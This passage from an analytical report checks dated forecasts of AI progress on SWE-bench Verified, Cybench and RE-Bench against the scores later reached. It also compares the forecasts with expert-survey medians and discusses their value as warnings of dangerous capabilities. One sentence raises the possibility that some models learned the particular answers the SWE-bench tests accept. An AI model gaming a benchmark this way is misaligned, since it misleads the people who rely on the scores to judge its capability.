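Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods, but slightly worse in the direct one. It is a poor guide to the average model, though. When the researchers predicted the scores of all models, including weaker ones, from one measure at a time, the error was 6.8 points for PC-1, 8.0 for the Arena rating, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. A small, cheap model and a flagship can come out on the same day, which would explain the large error for release date. For the best models, the date reflects both growth in compute and improvements in methods.

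The advantage of release dates is far from certain. Few models in the backtest were the best of their time, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

For the actual forecasts, the researchers predicted Arena ratings from release dates, then predicted benchmark scores from those ratings. They used Arena ratings instead of PC-1, which had done slightly better in the backtest, because many closed models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. The three benchmarks they forecast were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems from real Python projects; Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, which has seven machine-learning research problems. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1.

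They also separated simple from strong elicitation. For the simple condition, they gave models a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the strong condition, they added the best publicly reported results, which often came from agent software built for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62% with the best public software.

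The forecasts for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified were 54% with simple elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On Cybench, they were 55% and 66% respectively. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.73, based on scores that METR had obtained with little elicitation effort.

### What the models scored

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation was slightly too high. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the error probably came from the data used to fit the forecast, because models and agent software were both improving over that period. Better software alone had nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. A curve fitted to such scores projects continued gains from software, although a gain like that may happen only once.

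The forecast for simple elicitation was far too low. The benchmark's maintainers run every model with a basic agent whose only tool is a command line. In their February 2026 results, which Willison reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8%, nearly 23 points more than the forecast. The gap between simple and strong elicitation had shrunk from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4. Developers had probably trained models in many of the working habits that agent software used to supply.

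Longer thinking at test time can't be the main reason. The maintainers ran Opus 4.5 with high reasoning effort, but in Anthropic's tests the model did as well without extended thinking (80.9%) as with it (80.6%). Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all the models in their data predated the shift to reasoning models.

On Cybench, Opus 4.5 solved 82% of tasks on an average attempt. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and gave the model standard hacking tools, so the closer comparison is the strong forecast of 66%. That forecast was 16 points too low, and almost all of the error came from the release of Opus 4.5 late in the year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, had scored 60%. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 the following February instead of in November, the forecast might have looked quite good.

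The RE-Bench result is harder to compare. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a final score of 1.13, for Gemini 3 Pro. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It gave the model 16 attempts of two hours each and, on all but one task, counted the best. This may be stronger elicitation than in the data behind the forecast, as Pimpale and colleagues did not know in detail what agent software METR had used. But the missing tasks can't explain the whole difference, because even with zero on both, the average over seven tasks would have been 0.81, still above 0.73.

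For the three percentage forecasts with a matching result, the typical error was about 16 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest of the same method. Three results are too few for a reliable estimate, but one would expect larger errors when forecasting agent tasks 11 months ahead than when forecasting ordinary benchmarks over short test periods.

The forecast errors look different when measured in time instead of points. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when models would match a human expert's result on RE-Bench (a score of 1) and when they would solve 90% of the tasks in each of the other two benchmarks. For Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, a straight line in logits between each pair of forecasts gives a rough date for any score in between.

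| Benchmark and elicitation | Score | Date implied by the forecast | Date reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 76.8% | January 2027 | November 2025 | 14 months late |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 | At least 16 months late |
| SWE-bench Verified, strong | 80.9% | October 2025 | November 2025 | 1 month early |
| SWE-bench Verified, strong | 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month early |
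| Cybench, strong | 82% | July 2026 | November 2025 | 8 months late |
| RE-Bench | 1 | December 2026 | By November 2025 | At least 13 months late |

The dates in the fourth column are release dates, except for the two 90% results. For strong elicitation, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table of published scores, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April and no other model above 85%. Mythos Preview was not generally available, so a forecaster who counts only generally available models would date the 90% crossing later. For simple elicitation, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September with the same kind of basic agent the maintainers use.

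Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems contain errors. If those errors made the tests reject correct solutions, the 97% score would be hard to reach by solving the problems correctly. Either fewer problems have this kind of error, or some models have learned the particular answers that the tests accept.

The published date ranges included what happened. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation, the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of almost eight years is likely to contain the outcome, but it is of little use to someone who has to decide when to have safeguards ready.

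### Curves compared with human judgment

In a survey around the same time, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the same benchmarks for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and had some experience in AI, and many expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | 62% | 82% |
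| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The fitted curves did about as well as the median respondent on the first two benchmarks and much worse on the third. Respondents could account for reasoning models, whereas the curves extended the trend from earlier models. Some respondents cited faster progress from reasoning models as a reason for high forecasts on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

People who relied on judgment also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

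The survey's benchmark forecasts were good, but its forecasts of the models' wider effects were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, which it did. One event can't show that 30% was wrong, but Epoch AI found from the written explanations that many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

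### Forecasts from open families alone

None of the forecasts scored here came from an open-weight sweep alone. Finnveden used published results from a closed model family. Pimpale and colleagues backtested on a leaderboard of open models, but made their dated forecasts from the release dates and ratings of frontier models. Other researchers may well have made dated forecasts from open sweeps, including forecasts of dangerous capabilities, so the absence of such forecasts here is not evidence of how common or accurate they are.

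Each of the closest results from open families has a limitation. Owen's BIG-Bench projection and Ruan and colleagues' preregistered formulas included no dates, and the work on evaluation awareness supported at most a forecast of direction. Nobody can check Snell and colleagues' prediction for Llama 2, because Meta never released a large enough model.

Most of the support for the method comes from backtests, where known results can influence the researchers' choices, as they did when Ruan and colleagues chose to use three principal components. A forecaster working on the next generation of models doesn't have those results yet, and can't check whether developers have changed how they train.

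The forecasts for Cybench, which measures hacking, and RE-Bench, which measures AI research, are the closest in this record to dated forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Both forecast dates were too late, by about eight months for Cybench and more than a year for RE-Bench. When forecasts are used as warnings, predicting a date that is too late is more dangerous than predicting one that is too early.

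The table lists the forecasts from the closest match between fitted models and target to the loosest.

| Source models | Target | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Likely cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own small models | GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000-fold compute | A point on the fitted loss curve | Close match | – |
| OpenAI's own small models | GPT-4 on 149 HumanEval problems | 1,000-fold compute | Average log pass rate for six groups | Close, but too high for the easiest group | Unknown |
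| Meta's own small models, plus Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 405B on ARC Challenge | 3,800-fold compute | One accuracy score | Slightly too low | Unknown |
| Eight sizes of GPT-3 | Average over GPT-3's benchmarks | 1,000-fold compute or more | Near-best scores need at least 1,000-fold | GPT-4 roughly on trend at about 67-fold | Few shared benchmarks to check |
| Frontier models by release date | SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 11 months | 87% | 80.9% | Gains from agent software treated as a trend |
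| Frontier models by release date | Cybench, strong elicitation | 11 months | 66% | 82% | Reasoning models, and one strong late release |
| Frontier models by release date | SWE-bench Verified, simple elicitation | 11 months | 54% | 76.8% | Agent skills trained into the models |
| Frontier models by release date | RE-Bench | 11 months | 0.73 | 1.13 on five of seven tasks | Reasoning models, and perhaps stronger elicitation |
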